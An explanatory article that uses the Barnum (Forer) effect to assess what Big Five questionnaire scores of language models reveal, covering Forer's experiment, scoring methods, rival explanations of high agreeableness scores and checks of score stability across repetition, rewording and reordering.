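# The Barnum effect as a baseline for reading the personality scores of language models

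## The Barnum effect and how language models get personality scores

The Barnum effect, or Forer effect, is people's tendency to accept a description that fits almost anyone as an accurate account of themselves in particular. A Barnum statement is a sentence that nearly everyone would accept as true of themselves, and horoscopes are full of them. Psychologists have studied the effect since the 1940s, largely to warn their own profession that a client's agreement with a test report is poor evidence that the test works.

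Researchers now give personality questionnaires to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, and compute trait scores from the answers. The assistants often come out agreeable, conscientious, open and calm. Such a profile might describe any well-mannered assistant, so readers need a way to judge how much it tells them about a particular model. The Barnum effect can serve as a baseline for that judgement. To use it, readers need to know what Bertram Forer did in his classroom and what a personality score is when the respondent is a program.

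### Forer's experiment

Forer worked at a Veterans Administration clinic in Los Angeles and taught an introductory psychology class. He had told the class about his Diagnostic Interest Blank, and the students asked to take it. The test was built on a list of hobbies, reading matter, job duties and the secret hopes of one's ideal person. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) recounts that 39 students filled in the form and he promised each a short personality sketch. A week later he gave each student a typed sheet with their name on it, but the text was the same on all 39. He used a quiz that day as an excuse to seat the students two places apart so they wouldn't see each other's sheets.

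The text consisted of 13 statements, most of which Forer had taken from a newsstand astrology book. They included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself" and "Security is one of your major goals in life." A longer one described the reader as "extroverted, affable, sociable" at times and the opposite at other times.

After reading the sheet, the students rated, from 0 (poor) to 5 (perfect), how well the test revealed personality and how far the sketch revealed the basic characteristics of their own personality. Then they marked each statement as true, false or uncertain.

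Sixteen students rated the sketch 5, eighteen rated it 4, four rated it 3 and one rated it 2. Forer printed this distribution without its average, which is 166/39, or 4.26. The ratings of the test average 168/39, or 4.31, so the 4.3 that later authors quote matches either average. After collecting the papers, Forer read the first statement aloud and asked who had found something similar on their own sheet. Every hand went up, and the class burst out laughing.

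The answers to the single statements are less lopsided than the headline figure. On average, the students accepted 10.2 of the 13 statements. Thirty-eight of the 39 students agreed that they were critical of themselves, but only 18 accepted a statement about problems of sexual adjustment, and only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were unrealistic. Students who accepted more statements tended to rate the sketch higher, but they did not tend to rate the test higher. One student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but gave the test a 4. Forer concluded that people make mistakes more easily when they judge a whole description than when they judge it sentence by sentence.

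He thought the statements could be true and still be useless for telling people apart, much as having two eyes does not distinguish one vertebrate from another. People differ in how strongly they show a trait, and a sentence such as "you are critical of yourself" leaves out how strongly. The student who reads it does not know how self-critical everyone else is, and so mistakes a fact about people in general for a discovery about one person.

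### Meehl's name for it

Meehl (1956) named the effect seven years later in *Wanted—A Good Cookbook*. He complained that clinical psychologists were filling their reports with remarks that would suit nearly any patient. He wrote that it is not very illuminating to report that a known psychiatric patient has difficulty accepting his drives, has some trouble relating to others and may have sexual problems. His colleague Donald Paterson called such writing "personality description after the manner of P. T. Barnum", a reference to the circus owner. Meehl proposed the label "Barnum effect" to stigmatise the practice.

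The complaint was that safe statements are trivial and that they also make risky ones seem more credible. If a report contains ten sentences that are bound to be right and two specific inferences that may be wrong, the reader's confidence in the ten makes them more confident in the two.

This rests on an argument about base rates, the share of a population that has some characteristic. Meehl imagined a test that detects 80 percent of brain-damaged patients and wrongly flags 15 percent of the others, in a clinic where one patient in ten has brain damage. Among 1,000 patients, it flags 80 of the 100 who have the damage and 135 of the 900 who do not, so a positive result is wrong more often than it is right. When a characteristic is very common, a report can be highly accurate even though the test contributed nothing to it. If 95 percent of patients have the characteristic, a psychologist who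 ascribes it to everyone without testing anybody will be right 95 percent of the time.

### What makes people accept a description

*The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews dozens of experiments that followed Forer's design. It uses an older classification of Barnum statements into four kinds. Vague statements leave the reader to supply the content ("a certain amount of change and variety"). Double-headed statements cover both possibilities, as in "you are generally cheerful and optimistic but get depressed at times". Statements of the third kind describe what is typical of the reader's group. For example, few students would object to being told that studying is not always easy. Statements of the fourth kind flatter the reader.

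There is strong evidence that flattery makes people more likely to accept a personality sketch. In a 1955 study by Norman Sundberg, the sketches that people accepted most contained five favourable statements for every unfavourable one, compared with two for every unfavourable one in the sketches they accepted least. Later experimenters varied favourability directly, and nearly all found the same preference. However, Dickson and Kelly, drawing on the researchers themselves, note that turning a flattering statement into an unflattering one usually also changes how many people it is true of, so an experiment that seems to vary only the flattery may also be varying this base rate.

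People's acceptance of a sketch also depends on whether they think it was written for them. In a 1972 experiment, C. R. Snyder and a colleague told some participants that a sketch had been written specifically for them and told others that it was generally true of people. The first group found the identical text more accurate. Most replications found the same effect, though a few found only a weak trend. The apparent source of the sketch usually makes little difference. Participants accepted a sketch about as readily from a computer printout as from a handwritten sheet, and usually as readily from a student as from a psychologist. However, people accept unfavorable sketches more readily from someone of high status.

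Dickson and Kelly argue that gullibility alone doesn't explain why people accept Barnum statements, since many of the statements do fit and readers have nothing to compare them with. People's responses also depend on how the researcher words the question. In 1977, students told Roger Greene that a general sketch was accurate, but said no when he asked whether it described them as unique persons.

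The effect still appears in recent studies, at varying strength. In *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018) had 106 psychology students do two short computer tasks, one with colour words and one with geometrical patterns, and then showed them an adaptation of Forer's text as their result. The students rated how well the test had detected what they were like on a scale from 0 to 100, and the two groups averaged 83.85 and 78.62. Participants in *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions* all got the same report, which they believed an algorithm had produced for them, and rated the algorithm's accuracy at 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9.

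The Barnum effect can be much weaker outside the classroom. In *The Effect of Analytic Cognitive Style on Credulity*, Ballová Mikušková and Čavojová (2020) gave a Barnum profile to 473 adults from a survey agency's pool and combined several ratings of the profile and the method into one score. The average was 4.18 on a scale from 1 to 7. That is 53 percent of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top, compared with about 81 percent for Barberia and colleagues' students and 85 percent for Forer's. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but 4.3 out of 5 seems to be typical of students in a classroom rather than of people in general.

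### How a questionnaire yields a score

Unlike Forer's sketch, which was written before anyone rated it, the description from a personality questionnaire is based on the respondent's own ratings of many short statements, called items. A trait score computed from these ratings is called a self-report score.

Most of the questionnaires relevant here measure the Big Five, the five broad traits in the most widely used model of personality. The descriptions below largely follow *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised language models.

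| Trait | High scorers | Low scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | curious, drawn to beauty and new things | pragmatic, fond of routine |
| Conscientiousness | self-disciplined, dutiful, planning ahead | spontaneous, flexible, sometimes sloppy |
| Extraversion | sociable, talkative, energetic | quiet, reserved |
| Agreeableness | cooperative, concerned with harmony | competitive, blunt |
| Neuroticism | easily upset, vulnerable to stress | calm, emotionally stable |

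The Big Five Inventory, or BFI-44, has 44 items, each of which completes the sentence "I see myself as someone who ...". The respondent rates each item from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Another questionnaire, the IPIP-NEO-300, has 300 items, 60 of which measure neuroticism.

Some items are reverse-keyed, meaning that agreement lowers the trait score. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026) gives an example from neuroticism, where agreeing with "I worry about things" raises the score and agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it. Before averaging, the scorer reverses the answers to reverse-keyed items by subtracting them from the sum of the lowest and highest possible answers. On a scale from 1 to 5 that sum is 6, so a 5 becomes a 1 and a 2 becomes a 4.

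Three invented items for conscientiousness show the arithmetic.

| Item | Keying | Answer | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|
| I finish what I start. | forward | 5 | 5 |
| I check my work before handing it over. | forward | 4 | 4 |
| I leave things until the last minute. | reverse | 2 | 6 − 2 = 4 |

The score is (5 + 4 + 4)/3 = 4.33. Without the reversal it would have been 3.67, and the respondent's denial of putting things off would have counted against them. Reverse-keyed items also guard against indiscriminate agreement. Someone who answers 4 to all three items without reading them gets 4, 4 and 2, which average 3.33 instead of 4. The protection is only partial here because two of the three items are keyed in the same direction. Sixteen of the 44 items in the BFI-44 are reverse-keyed, as are 27 of the 60 neuroticism items in the IPIP-NEO-300.

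Psychologists rarely interpret a person's raw average without comparing it with other people's scores. They often convert it to a T score, on which 50 is the average of the reference group and 10 points are one standard deviation. For a 240-item questionnaire, *A New Way of Looking at the Barnum Effect* (Poškus, 2014) uses scoring rules that count a T score from 45 to 55 as a moderate level of the trait and 56 or more as high. An average of 4.33 out of 5 may therefore be high on one scale and ordinary on another, depending on how most people answer.

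### Giving the questionnaire to a model

To test a language model, the researcher has to turn each item into a prompt, the text to which the model responds. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, describes the full procedure for 25 models from 17 developers, including leading models of spring 2026 such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Contreras gave each model a standing instruction to rate how well a personality statement described it and to return only a whole number from 1 to 5, with a note that there were no correct or incorrect answers. The statement followed, in the "I see myself as someone who" form. A program then read the number and subtracted it from 6 if the item was reverse-keyed.

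Each item went into a new conversation, so the model had no record of its earlier answers. Contreras repeated every item 30 times, which comes to 44 × 30 × 25 = 33,000 answers for the BFI-44 alone. The models rarely refused to answer.

Contreras repeated the runs because a model's answer can vary. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how it picks among them. Contreras used a temperature of 1, at which the model draws answers in proportion to their probabilities. If a model gives the answer 4 a probability of 0.7 and the answer 5 a probability of 0.3, its average over many runs will approach 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.3. The probabilities were available for seven of the 25 models, so Contreras could calculate this expected value directly for those models. It agreed almost perfectly with the average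 over 30 runs, with a mean correlation of .999.

Meyer and colleagues ran their 56 models at a temperature of 0, at which a model always gives its most probable answer. The model in the example would answer 4 every time. This makes results reproducible but hides how close in probability the second most probable answer was.

Researchers can also keep the earlier items in view or put the whole list into one prompt, which is closer to filling in a paper form. The model can then match later answers to earlier ones, which may account for some of the consistency across items. When each item gets a fresh conversation, the earlier answers aren't available, so any agreement between two answers has to come from the model and the common wording of the prompts. Meyer and colleagues ran their tests both ways.

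All of these models had gone through post-training. A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of writing. The pretrained model can continue a document, but it is not yet a dependable assistant. Post-training makes it one, typically by having the model imitate good replies and by rewarding replies that people or other programs rate highly. Developers also use this stage to shape the model's character, and some publish specifications of the values and personality they are aiming for.

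Some of this probably affects how models answer a questionnaire. Contreras suggests that post-training gives models a coherent way of presenting themselves as a "helpful assistant", which then influences how they describe themselves. Testing this hypothesis about the cause would require a comparison with models that have had only pretraining. Meyer and colleagues left such models out of their study and list the comparison as future work.

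### The profile that assistants usually report

In *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025), ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini all scored high in openness and agreeableness and comparatively low in neuroticism. Grok was more extraverted and conscientious, ChatGPT was more introverted and less conscientious, and Gemini was introverted but highly conscientious. The shared profile is therefore curious, kind and calm. Conscientiousness is often high too, though less consistently, and extraversion varies. *Decoding Emergent Big Five Traits in Large Language Models* (2025) partly fits this pattern, since the models it compares differed significantly on every trait except neuroticism.

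The evaluation method affects how pronounced the profile looks. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives scores for the same models under four protocols. For one model, agreeableness exceeded neuroticism by 35 points under one protocol (77.5 against 42.5) and by 83 under another (95.3 against 12.1).

Calm is the least certain part of the profile. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) reports that almost all the models it covers scored high for neuroticism on an older questionnaire, the Eysenck Personality Inventory. Many of these models also had raised scores for anxiety and depression. A low neuroticism score on a Big Five questionnaire therefore depends on both the model and the questionnaire, and a different questionnaire may reverse it.

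The usual profile, when it appears, closely resembles one that people accept about themselves. Poškus gave 60 students a deliberately flattering Big Five description, low in neuroticism and high in the other four traits, regardless of their answers. They gave its accuracy a median rating of 6 out of 7, the same as the median among 61 students who received their real results.

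## What the comparison with the Barnum effect can and cannot show

The Barnum effect supports only some of the steps in the argument for ignoring the profile that assistants usually report. A reader may want to ignore that profile altogether because it looks so much like a flattering sketch.

### The argument for discounting a high score

The argument concerns dispositions. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way that persists across situations and wordings.

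1. Most assistant models report much the same profile on a Big Five questionnaire: agreeable, conscientious, open and calm.
2. An answer that nearly every respondent gives reveals little about how one respondent differs from the rest.
3. So the usual profile reveals little about how a particular model differs from other assistants.
4. A model could report this profile without having the matching dispositions.
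5. If a model would give the same answers with or without a disposition, its answers are no evidence that it has the disposition.
6. So the usual profile is no evidence that the model is agreeable, conscientious, open or calm.

Premise 1 is fairly well supported. In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) reviewed Big Five research on language models and found that most of it reports this profile. Premise 2 is Forer's point about statements that fit everyone. He considered each one "a description of a cultural group rather than a personal psychological datum". A high agreeableness score may likewise describe assistants as a group, so the inference to 3 is sound.

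The inference to 6 fails because premise 4 is only that a model *could* report the profile without having the dispositions, while premise 5 is about models that *would* report it whether or not they had them. Forer's experiment doesn't supply the missing step, because his students' agreement with the statements didn't show that the statements were false.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on this. Suppose that 100 assistants take an agreeableness questionnaire and 90 of them score high. Either of these cases would produce that result:

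| | The questionnaire works | The questionnaire does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable models | 90, of which 89 score high | 50, of which 45 score high |
| Disagreeable models | 10, of which 1 scores high | 50, of which 45 score high |
| All high scorers | 90 | 90 |
| Share of high scorers that are agreeable | 89/90 = 99% | 45/90 = 50% |

A researcher who sees only the 90 high scores cannot tell which case applies. Disagreeable models score high 1 time in 10 in one case and 9 times in 10 in the other. To measure that rate, the researcher needs another way to identify the disagreeable models.

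Even when the questionnaire works, a reader learns little from a high score. If they already knew that 90 percent of assistants are agreeable, a high score would raise their confidence that a particular model is agreeable from 90 to 99 percent. They would learn much more from a low score, since nine of the ten low scorers are disagreeable. So if the questionnaire works, a model that departs from the usual profile deserves more attention than one that fits it.

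### How rating items differs from accepting a sketch

Forer's students judged a finished description that they believed their teacher had written for them, whereas a model rates separate statements without being told that they describe it. Forer also wanted sentences that would fit as many people as possible, while a questionnaire needs items on which people disagree.

People give varied answers to a statement about being considerate, for example, but nearly all assistants may agree with it. Dickson and Kelly similarly suggest that different cultural groups may accept different Barnum statements. Whether a sentence is a Barnum statement therefore depends on who is answering as well as on how it is worded.

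Vanity may also be part of why people accept Barnum sketches. In a 1965 experiment that Dickson and Kelly review, participants with a greater need for approval accepted flattering sketches more readily and unflattering ones less readily, with correlations of about .3 for both. A model's answers can be flattering without any such need, since its training may make the considerate answer the most probable.

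In people, though, rating questionnaire items and rating bogus feedback are closely related. In a 1979 experiment, 40 participants rated how accurately a list of questionnaire items described them, then rated an equivalent list of bogus feedback. Those who rated the items highly also rated the feedback highly, and the correlation was about as strong as the measures allowed. Participants still accepted the feedback more readily than the items, so presenting a statement as a test result seems to make people more likely to accept it.

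A description can also influence how people answer a questionnaire afterwards. Dickson and Kelly describe a 1974 experiment in which participants read an astrological profile that called them either high or low in dominance and liking for change. Those who read the high version then rated themselves higher on a personality inventory. It is unclear whether their behaviour also changed. Something similar may happen when developers train an assistant towards a written account of its character and researchers then ask it to describe itself.

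The Barnum effect applies directly to the people who read the scores. Forer warned against treating agreement from the client, or from anyone who knows the client well, as proof that a reading is accurate. A night-club handwriting analyst once told him that clients' agreement with his readings was scientific proof of his method. Forer replied that a psychologist could do a reading blindfolded and get just as much agreement. A user who immediately recognises their favourite assistant in a profile that calls it kind and conscientious is offering the same sort of proof, because they might have recognised it just as quickly in a rival assistant's profile.

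### True of the model, or truer of it than of others

Christopher Layne doubted that gullibility explains the Barnum effect before Dickson and Kelly did. He argued in 1979 that accepting Barnum statements is usually rational, because they are true of most people and therefore probably true of the reader.

One reply is that the statements are less universal than this supposes. Rutledge (1995), in *Students' Sophistication Level and Confidence in Testing Procedures Predicts Susceptibility*, cites Baucom and Greene, who found in 1979 that only 7 of 12 of the usual statements were nearly universal among students. Fewer than two-thirds of the students called the other five true. But the students also estimated very accurately how many of their peers would accept each statement, as one would expect of Layne's sensible readers.

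Another reply is that people wrongly take the fit to be specific to them. Dickson and Kelly cite four studies in which participants rated their sketch as truer of themselves than of people in general. When everyone gets the same sketch, it can't be truer of each of them than of the others. But students in a 1984 experiment by Harris and Greene found Barnum feedback more accurate than their real test results but less individual. Dickson and Kelly suggest that people may distinguish accuracy from individuality only when a researcher asks directly.

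Rutledge did ask directly, and got a different result. Among 35 students who received Forer's sketch or a more flattering version, ratings of accuracy and uniqueness correlated at .76. Rutledge took this as evidence against Harris and Greene, but the correlation shows only that students who rated the sketch higher on accuracy also tended to rate it higher on uniqueness. Students with more confidence in testing rated its accuracy at 85.9 out of 100 on average, and those with less confidence rated it at 72.2. Their average uniqueness ratings were 3.9 and 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 5, or only 72.5 and 52.5 percent of the way up the scale. So the students may well have found the sketch more accurate than unique, though the two scales are hard to compare. The uniqueness question also invited a high rating by mentioning that someone had tried to make the profile fit them as a unique individual.

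A 1981 experiment separately varied whether statements were true of each participant and whether they were common in the population. Participants rated true statements as more accurate and more unique than false ones, as Layne's account predicts. But they also rated common statements as more unique than rare ones, even though common statements apply to more people.

Layne was still defending the rational account in 1999. Two researchers had found that women accepted friends' bogus test interpretations more readily than men did, and had attributed this to helpfulness. Layne proposed that women had reason to expect more accurate interpretations from their friends. The results of a pilot study were in that direction but just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

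Layne seems to be mostly right about why people accept many Barnum statements. People are much less reliable when they judge whether a statement sets them apart from other people.

Whether a self-description is true of a model and whether it is truer of that model than of others are also separate questions, and any combination of answers is possible. If developers reward considerate replies in every model they train, every assistant may have become considerate. A high agreeableness score would then reflect a real disposition that the model shares with its competitors. The examples in this table are invented.

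| | Most assistants describe themselves this way | Only this model describes itself this way |
|---|---|---|
| **True of the model** | It calls itself polite, and it is polite to users. | It calls itself blunt, and it criticises drafts that other assistants praise. |
| **False of the model** | It claims to check its work carefully, but it hands over calculations with obvious errors. | It calls itself blunt, but it praises the same weak drafts as every other assistant. |

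A researcher can tell whether a model's answers are unusual by comparing them with other models' answers, but has to look at what the model does to tell whether they are true. For example, a model might give the unusual answer that it is blunt and still praise everything.

Psychologists have run into this problem with descriptions of whole groups of people. Sher (1997), in *Psychological Characteristics of Children of Alcoholics*, discusses popular books that said, for example, that adult children of alcoholics are either super responsible or super irresponsible. In 1992, Sher and two colleagues gave young adults a personality inventory and then showed them profiles supposedly based on their answers. Some profiles used the popular descriptions and others used standard Barnum statements. Participants found the popular descriptions highly accurate whether or not they had an alcoholic parent,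 and about as accurate as the Barnum statements.

Sher also warns that the choice of comparison group matters. Children of alcoholics may differ from the general population but closely resemble children whose parents have other serious problems. Likewise, an assistant's agreeableness may stand out against people in general, or against models that have had only pretraining, but not against other assistants, so a claim that a trait is distinctive needs to specify the comparison group.

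There is some evidence that models differ once researchers set aside what they have in common. *Machine individuality* (2026) analyses models' ratings of words on 14 scales, including how moral or pleasant the thing named is. It separates the ratings into a consensus that the models share, each model's general tendency to rate towards one end of the scale, and each model's deviations on particular words. Those deviations account for between 4.8 and 34.0 percent of the variation, depending on the scale, and they form a coherent pattern across scales. However, rating words differs from describing oneself, and the paper leaves open whether the deviations have practical consequences.

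### Whether models have personality traits at all

The table rests on the assumption that "agreeable" can be true of a model. Zierahn and colleagues doubt that the word can apply to a model in the sense psychologists intend. They compare six features found in many definitions of a personality trait with published studies, and conclude that models' questionnaire responses don't fully meet any of them.

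A trait is supposed to be an internal factor that underlies a person's answers, stays stable over time, and influences behaviour. Zierahn and colleagues find the evidence on these three features mixed or too limited. Some studies report coherent answers across items, while others find that they change with the test format. Repeated testing gave similar scores in some studies and unstable scores in another. Personalities induced through a prompt can affect how a model writes or takes risks, but models' self-reported traits do not consistently predict their behaviour.

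The evidence against consistency across situations is stronger. Zierahn and colleagues cite a dozen studies in which scores shifted with the prompt or the context, and many more in which models took on whatever personality the researcher requested. The requested personalities are the weaker objection, since a model that can play a role may still behave consistently when no role is requested. A score that moves after a small change of wording is more worrying, because nobody has asked the model to be different.

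Traits are also supposed to capture differences between individuals. On this point, Zierahn and colleagues treat the shared, socially desirable profile as strong evidence against traits in models. That evidence bears much more on whether a profile is distinctive than on whether it is true. If everyone in a town were kind, a kindness questionnaire could correctly describe each resident as kind but could not tell the residents apart.

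The last of the six features is that traits usefully summarise behaviour. Zierahn and colleagues think human traits do this badly for models, and point to items such as "I leave my belongings around", which can't literally apply to a program. They also cite a study in which models' answers had a different structure from people's, so the same total score may not mean the same thing for a model as for a person. Their other evidence is that models frequently refuse to answer, but this looks dated because Contreras's 25 models rarely refused.

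A reader who shares these doubts can still interpret the scores more weakly, as response tendencies under standard prompts. A high agreeableness score then means that the model tends to choose answers that count as agreeable when given these items and this instruction. Zierahn and colleagues suggest something similar, that the tests might capture easily changed patterns that matter to people who work with a model, provided that researchers test this instead of assuming it. The weaker reading doesn't require a model to have a personality in the human sense, and it gives no grounds to expect the model to be kind outside the questionnaire.

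### Rival explanations of a high score

Forer pointed out that contradictory theories can lead to the same prediction, so a correct prediction does not prove the theory behind it. Similarly, a high agreeableness score does not prove any one explanation, because several predict it. Testing each explanation requires a different control.

| Explanation | How it would produce the high score | Control |
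|---|---|---|
| Accident of the prompt | One wording or item order happens to favour high answers. | Repeat, reword and reorder the questionnaire. |
| Direction bias | The model leans towards the "agree" end whatever the item says, and most items are forward-keyed. | Compare answers to forward and reverse-keyed items. |
| Desirability bias | The model chooses the answer that makes it look good. | Use forced choice, where the model says which of two equally flattering statements fits better. |
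| Generic profile | Nearly all assistants give these answers. | Subtract the average answers of a comparison group. |
| Acceptance of any description | The model agrees with whatever account of itself the prompt suggests. | Offer the model a false profile. |
| Learned self-description | Post-training taught the model to call itself kind without making it act kindly. | Compare its answers with its behaviour. |
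| Real disposition | The model tends to act agreeably across situations. | No single control is enough; look for agreeable behaviour that persists after the other checks. |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. A model may be kind, prefer flattering answers and tend to choose "agree", all of which would raise the same score. The generic profile is a special case because it counts only against the claim that the model stands out, and the model may still have a real disposition.

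Direction bias has little to do with the Barnum effect. People accept Barnum statements because of their content, whereas a model with a strong direction bias would agree with almost anything, including "I am rude to strangers". Direction bias may still be the most important rival explanation, because Meyer and colleagues found that their 56 models differed mainly in this kind of response bias, while people differed mainly in their traits.

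It makes sense to begin with repetition and rewording. Both are easy to do, and if a score changes whenever the items are reordered, there is no stable score to apply the later controls to.

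## Checking that the score survives repetition, rewording and reordering

To check whether a self-report score is stable, a researcher gives the questionnaire again with changes that shouldn't matter and sees how far the score moves.

### The procedure

The researcher keeps the model version and the questionnaire fixed and makes these changes:

1. Repeat each item in a new conversation with the same wording. Any difference comes mainly from the randomness in how the model picks its answer.
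2. Paraphrase the items without changing their meaning.
3. Reverse the answer options, so that the list starts with "strongly disagree" instead of "strongly agree".
4. Shuffle the items. They have to share a conversation for this, because a model that sees one item at a time has no order to react to.
5. Change the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model gets before the conversation begins. The new instruction should be as neutral as the old one. If it tells the model to be rude, a lower agreeableness score shows only that the model complied.

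Any report of the result should give the spread next to the mean. A score of 4.2 is much more informative if the reader also knows that its standard deviation, the typical distance of single results from the average, was 0.1 across repeated runs and 0.4 across wordings.

Paraphrases need some care, because near-identical ones hide a model's sensitivity to wording and ones that change the meaning exaggerate it. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) suggests using six to ten wordings and having two experts confirm beforehand that they are equivalent. The paper's advice is for studies in which models grade learners' English, but most of it applies here too.

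Some apparent stability comes from the software. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that some research programs store a model's reply and return it whenever the same question is repeated, which makes the model look perfectly consistent. Lin also advises against testing through a chat website, where a memory feature or custom instructions may affect the answers. Repetition is still necessary with the temperature set to 0, since answers can vary with rounding errors in the computation or after an unannounced update, and that setting doesn't test the effect of wording. Schelb and Garcia (2025), in *R.U.Psycho?*, offer a free Python package for running such experiments reproducibly.

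### How many runs, and of what

Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or continuing until the 95 percent confidence interval extends no more than 0.2 points either side of the mean on a five-point scale. The half-width of that interval is roughly 1.96 × SD/√n, where SD is the standard deviation across runs and n is the number of runs. An SD of 0.3 therefore requires about 9 runs, 0.5 about 25 and 1.0 about 97.

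More runs of the same prompt only make the average for that prompt more precise. Suppose a model's score has a standard deviation of 0.3 between wordings and 0.2 between runs of the same wording. With k wordings and n runs of each, a simplified version of Kishore's formula gives the variance of the overall average as 0.3²/k + 0.2²/(k × n). The three designs below all use 100 runs in total.

| Design | Standard error of the average |
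|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | √(0.09 + 0.0004) = 0.30 |
| 10 wordings, 10 runs each | √(0.009 + 0.0004) = 0.10 |
| 100 wordings, 1 run each | √(0.0009 + 0.0004) = 0.04 |

A researcher who used the first design and calculated the standard error from the runs alone would get 0.2/√100 = 0.02, which is fifteen times too small.

Kishore shows the same pattern in simulated grading data. Going from one run to five raised a reliability coefficient from .74 to .78, while going from one prompt to four raised it to .84. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports that, in real data from models that judge texts, the usual standard errors were 53 to 70 percent smaller than they should have been. But in Messing's safety data, prompt wording contributed less than 0.5 percent of the variance, and most of the error came from the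 choice of judging model. A small pilot study can show which changes matter for a given questionnaire.

Repeated runs of a model also draw on the same answer probabilities, so they are not independent respondents. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) warns that treating them as separate participants inflates the sample size and makes confidence intervals too narrow. Suppose two models average 4.20 and 4.25 over 1,000 runs each, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The difference is 3.7 standard errors, which is highly significant, but a single rewording could reverse it. For a claim about assistants in general, the sample size is the number of models tested.

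Having one model answer as many personas doesn't show that a questionnaire is reliable for that model. Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023), in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, criticise an earlier study that had a single model play a population of respondents and calculated the questionnaire's reliability from its answers. They compare this to asking one person to act out many people and concluding from the performance that the test works.

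### Evidence that scores move

Gupta and colleagues were among the first to test how much the prompt affects personality scores. They gave a 300-item Big Five questionnaire to ChatGPT and three Llama 2 models, using three prompts from other researchers' studies. One prompt lists the answer options by letter, another numbers them, and the third asks for a number from 1 to 5. ChatGPT's average scores were as follows:

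| Trait | Lettered options | Numbered options | Number only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.48 | 3.32 | 2.57 |
| Conscientiousness | 4.35 | 3.30 | 2.53 |
| Extraversion | 4.57 | 3.22 | 2.47 |
| Agreeableness | 3.72 | 3.08 | 2.68 |
| Neuroticism | 4.27 | 3.20 | 2.52 |

ChatGPT looks very open in the first column and slightly closed in the last. Its scores on all five traits, including neuroticism, fall from left to right. If ChatGPT were only presenting itself less favourably, its neuroticism score would have risen while the others fell. The prompts seem to have changed how ChatGPT used the scale rather than which personality it reported.

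Gupta and colleagues then reversed the order of the options or the direction of the scale. This moved ChatGPT's openness from 2.57 to 3.60 under the number-only prompt, although earlier research had found that people's results don't depend on the order of the options. Across both experiments, ChatGPT's scores differed significantly in 29 of 30 tests, and each Llama 2 model's scores did so in 19 to 26 of 30.

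Newer models may be less sensitive to the order of the options. *AuAu* (2026), a benchmark for authoritarian attitudes, reports that reversing the options on its rating-scale questions raised the average result by only 0.03, within the margin of error. Those questions are not about personality, so this is only indirect evidence about personality scores.

*Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of stability. The researchers collected more than two million answers, mostly from openly available models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The models answered the BFI-44 and 27 items on the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers shuffled the items into 250 random orders and had a model write 100 paraphrases of each item. Two of the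 researchers checked the paraphrases. They used a temperature of 0 to minimize random variation, except in the experiments on reasoning.

Larger models gave more consistent answers, but even those with over 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. A model that answers an item with 4 nine times in ten and 5 the remaining time has a standard deviation of 0.3. The BFI-44 has nine agreeableness items, so if each varies independently by 0.3, their average varies by 0.3/√9 = 0.1, but if they all rise and fall together, the average varies by 0.3. Variation of this size could easily change which of two similar assistants scores higher, though it wouldn't turn an agreeable profile into a hostile one.

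Surprisingly, models' answers varied more in most cases when they reasoned step by step first. Tosato and colleagues suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and that these justifications lead to different answers. Most of the reasoning models they could check also assigned higher probabilities to the text they produced, so a model can be more confident in each answer while its answers agree less with one another.

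Keeping earlier items in the conversation also had a surprising effect, making models with fewer than 50 billion parameters much less consistent and larger models more consistent. The result for larger models is tentative because the comparison included only four of them, though it would fit with large models matching their earlier answers.

Tosato and colleagues also tested whether the answers varied because the items asked a program about human feelings. They rewrote such items to suit a language model, changing one about being depressed to "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers varied about as much as before.

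### Evidence that scores hold

Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*. They combined 5 instructions, 5 wordings of the items, 10 languages, 5 ways of labelling the options and 2 option orders to make 2,500 versions of the BFI-44. Four models answered every version, with the items in random order.

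Huang and colleagues judged the questionnaire reliable. About 97 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's results fell into one cluster, and its trait scores had standard deviations of about 0.4, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 between people. They retested the model every two weeks for about four months and found almost no significant change, even though OpenAI had updated it during that time.

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as stable. Huang and colleagues ask whether one model's scores vary less than scores differ between people, whereas Gupta and colleagues ask whether two prompts give significantly different scores. A model can meet the first standard and fail the second. Huang's standard deviations are no smaller than the 0.3 that Tosato and colleagues consider worrying, though the figures aren't strictly comparable because Huang's are for whole traits and include changes of language.

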